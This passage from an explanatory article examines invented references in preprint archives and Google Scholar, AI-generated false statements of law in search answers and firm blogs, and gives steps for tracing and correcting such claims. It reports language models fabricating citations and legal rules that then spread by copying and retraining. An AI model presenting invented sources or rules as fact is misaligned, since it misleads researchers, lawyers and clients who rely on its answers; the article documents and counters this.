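| arXiv | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |

The four archives would have taken in a total of about 147,000 invented references in 2025 if the trend continued to the end of the year. The rise was steepest from mid-2024. On arXiv, fields whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more untraceable references. This fits with language models having caused most of the increase, although the method cannot prove that a model caused any single reference.

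SSRN papers list about 64 references on average, so a rate of 1.91% means an average of about 1.2 invented references per paper, though they are not spread evenly. Zhao and colleagues argue that most of the problem comes from many papers with a few bad references each, and their arXiv figures support this. On SSRN, however, the share of papers in which at least half of the references were untraceable rose by two percentage points. If those papers had reference lists of ordinary length, they would account for more than half of the 1.91%. A small group of very careless authors may therefore account for more of the problem on SSRN than elsewhere.

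Review before publication removed few of these references. Of the untraceable references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% were still there in the published versions. Some may have been real but obscure works that editors were right to keep, so the survival rate for invented references could be somewhat lower. Moderators at arXiv, who screen papers before posting them, rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through.

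### When the index contains the error

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for old books that are not online, but it also means that an invented reference can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" supposedly presented at a 2024 conference. It does not appear among the conference's papers, but Google Scholar lists it and more than one paper has cited it.

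An author who finds a false reference in Google Scholar may reasonably conclude that the cited work exists. Sakai and colleagues therefore warn against treating a false reference as proof that the author who cited it used AI, since the author may have copied it from Google Scholar by hand.

Copying also makes these errors harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. An invented work that enough people have copied would pass that test, so the method will miss some of the most widely copied inventions. GPT-5 used similar evidence to confirm the real case *Walters v. Benedict College*, and it could have accepted a fake case in the same way if another court document had cited it.

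Errors can also return to language models through training. Developers train models on open web pages and research papers, including those in these archives, so a new model may learn false statements that an older one made up. Zhao and colleagues call this a feedback loop but did not test it. It is plausible because training does not separate a false statement copied onto fifty pages from a true one. It is unknown how often this has happened with legal errors.

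An error that reaches an answer through search is easier to correct than one a model learned in training. If Paxton corrected its post, Google's answer could change the next time the software read the page. A model that learned the false rule in training would keep it at least until its developer retrained it, though a search might turn up the correct rule before then.

An article in Attorney at Law Magazine describes the same loop for law firms' websites. In its account, an agency uses AI to write a post on, say, filing deadlines, nobody with legal training reads it, and search software then quotes it to people who need to know the deadline. The article's author runs a company that sells legally reviewed web content, and his examples of harm are hypothetical. But the Pennsylvania case does show that search software picks up false statements of law from company blogs.

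### How far the research applies to law

Simkin and Roychowdhury's numbers come from famous physics papers and do not transfer directly to law, since lawyers may copy more or less than physicists. A researcher could repeat their method with briefs by looking for the same mistyped volume number in filings by different firms. Briefs from the same firm would have to count as one source, since lawyers often reuse their own paragraphs.

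The 1.91% figure for SSRN covers many subjects besides law, and the study gives no separate figure for legal scholarship. It also doesn't measure fake cases, because the software looked for academic titles and set aside other kinds of source, which would normally include court decisions and statutes.

Case citations have some protection against errors that academic citations lack. Westlaw and Lexis get opinions from courts and do not normally create an entry for a case just because a brief cites it. A fake case usually has to appear in a judge's opinion before it reaches their case-law collections, as *Varghese* did. An opposing lawyer also has more reason to look for errors than a scientist reviewing a paper, who seldom gains anything by checking its references.

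Zhao and colleagues suggest that such errors are probably more common in legal filings than in science, and harder to detect. They have no data on filings, and it seems doubtful that invented cases are harder to detect, because a lawyer can look one up in minutes. Their suggestion is more convincing for legal commentary and compliance documents, where a false statement often has no citation to check.

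Greenberg's findings probably apply best to this kind of writing. Law firms' newsletters, vendors' guides and state-by-state surveys work much like review articles, since readers use them instead of the original rules. They can also make a statement sound more certain than it was in the source. The Legal AI Governance page on Pennsylvania correctly explains that the bar associations' opinion is advisory and binds no court, but its closing summary for small firms calls the same opinion "the governing standard". Somebody who copied only the summary could easily present advice as a requirement.

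Repetition can also turn a legal error into law. If an appeals court adopts a false account of an earlier case, the lower courts beneath it may have to follow the new ruling. A false claim about muscle disease, by contrast, does not change the disease, however many papers repeat it. Copying errors in statutes can have lasting effects too. Above the Law reports that an 1874 compilation of federal laws left out words that Congress had included in the civil rights statute now known as Section 1983, and argues that the modern rule protecting officials from many lawsuits rests on that omission. How much the omission influenced later judges is open to dispute, but most readers relied on the compilation instead of the original.

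### Tracing and correcting a claim

A law firm, publisher or compliance team can stop a false statement of law from spreading by tracing its source before repeating it. The first five steps below apply before publication, and the last three are for errors already published.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could be wrong. "Pennsylvania requires AI disclosure" is too vague to check. A better version names who made the rule, whom it binds, which courts it covers and when it took effect. If nobody can fill in the first of these, the claim is already doubtful.

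2. Follow the source to its own source, and keep going until you reach the body with the power to make the rule. Write down each page on the way. Paxton's post has no source for its Pennsylvania claim, so the trail ends there and the claim should not go any further on that evidence.

3. Look for the rule on the official site of the court, legislature or regulator, as the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* also advise people without lawyers to do. If there is nothing to find, write "we found no statewide rule as of" the date, and mention any local rules that turned up.

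4. Count origins instead of pages. Google's answer, Paxton's post and Twinladder's page look like three sources, but they share their wording and none leads to a rule, so together they are worth no more than one unsupported statement. This applies to welcome corrections as well. Above the Law relied partly on Alenduff's tracker for its account of Pennsylvania law, so the two are not fully independent. The text of the bar opinion and the courts' own rules are what settle the question.

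5. Publish the claim with a link to the official text and the date of the check. Legal AI Governance does much of this. Its Pennsylvania page gives the number and date of the bar opinion, tells readers to verify the primary source, and ends with "Last verified: April 24, 2026". A reader in December can see that the page is more than seven months old and look for changes.

6. Correct an error on the same page and at the same address, with a dated note. Deleting the page would leave everyone who copied it without a way to learn that it was wrong. Put the correct rule first, in a full sentence: "Pennsylvania has no statewide rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in court filings, but some judges and at least one county court require it." The note can then explain that an earlier version described a statewide requirement. Avoid reprinting the false sentence as a separate line, because search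 software may pick it up without the explanation, much as Westlaw and Lexis first loaded *Varghese* as ordinary text.

7. Notify the people who relied on the page. Searching for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks will find many of the copies. Send each publisher the official source along with the correction, so that they don't have to take one website's word over another's. Clients who received the statement in a newsletter or a letter of advice need a direct message, since they are unlikely to visit the page again.

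8. Report the error to any search company or chatbot maker whose product repeats it, and run the search again a few weeks later. Try several wordings, because the Pennsylvania answer changed when the person searching added a date. If the false answer is still there, look at the pages it links to, since one of them may be a copy that nobody has corrected.
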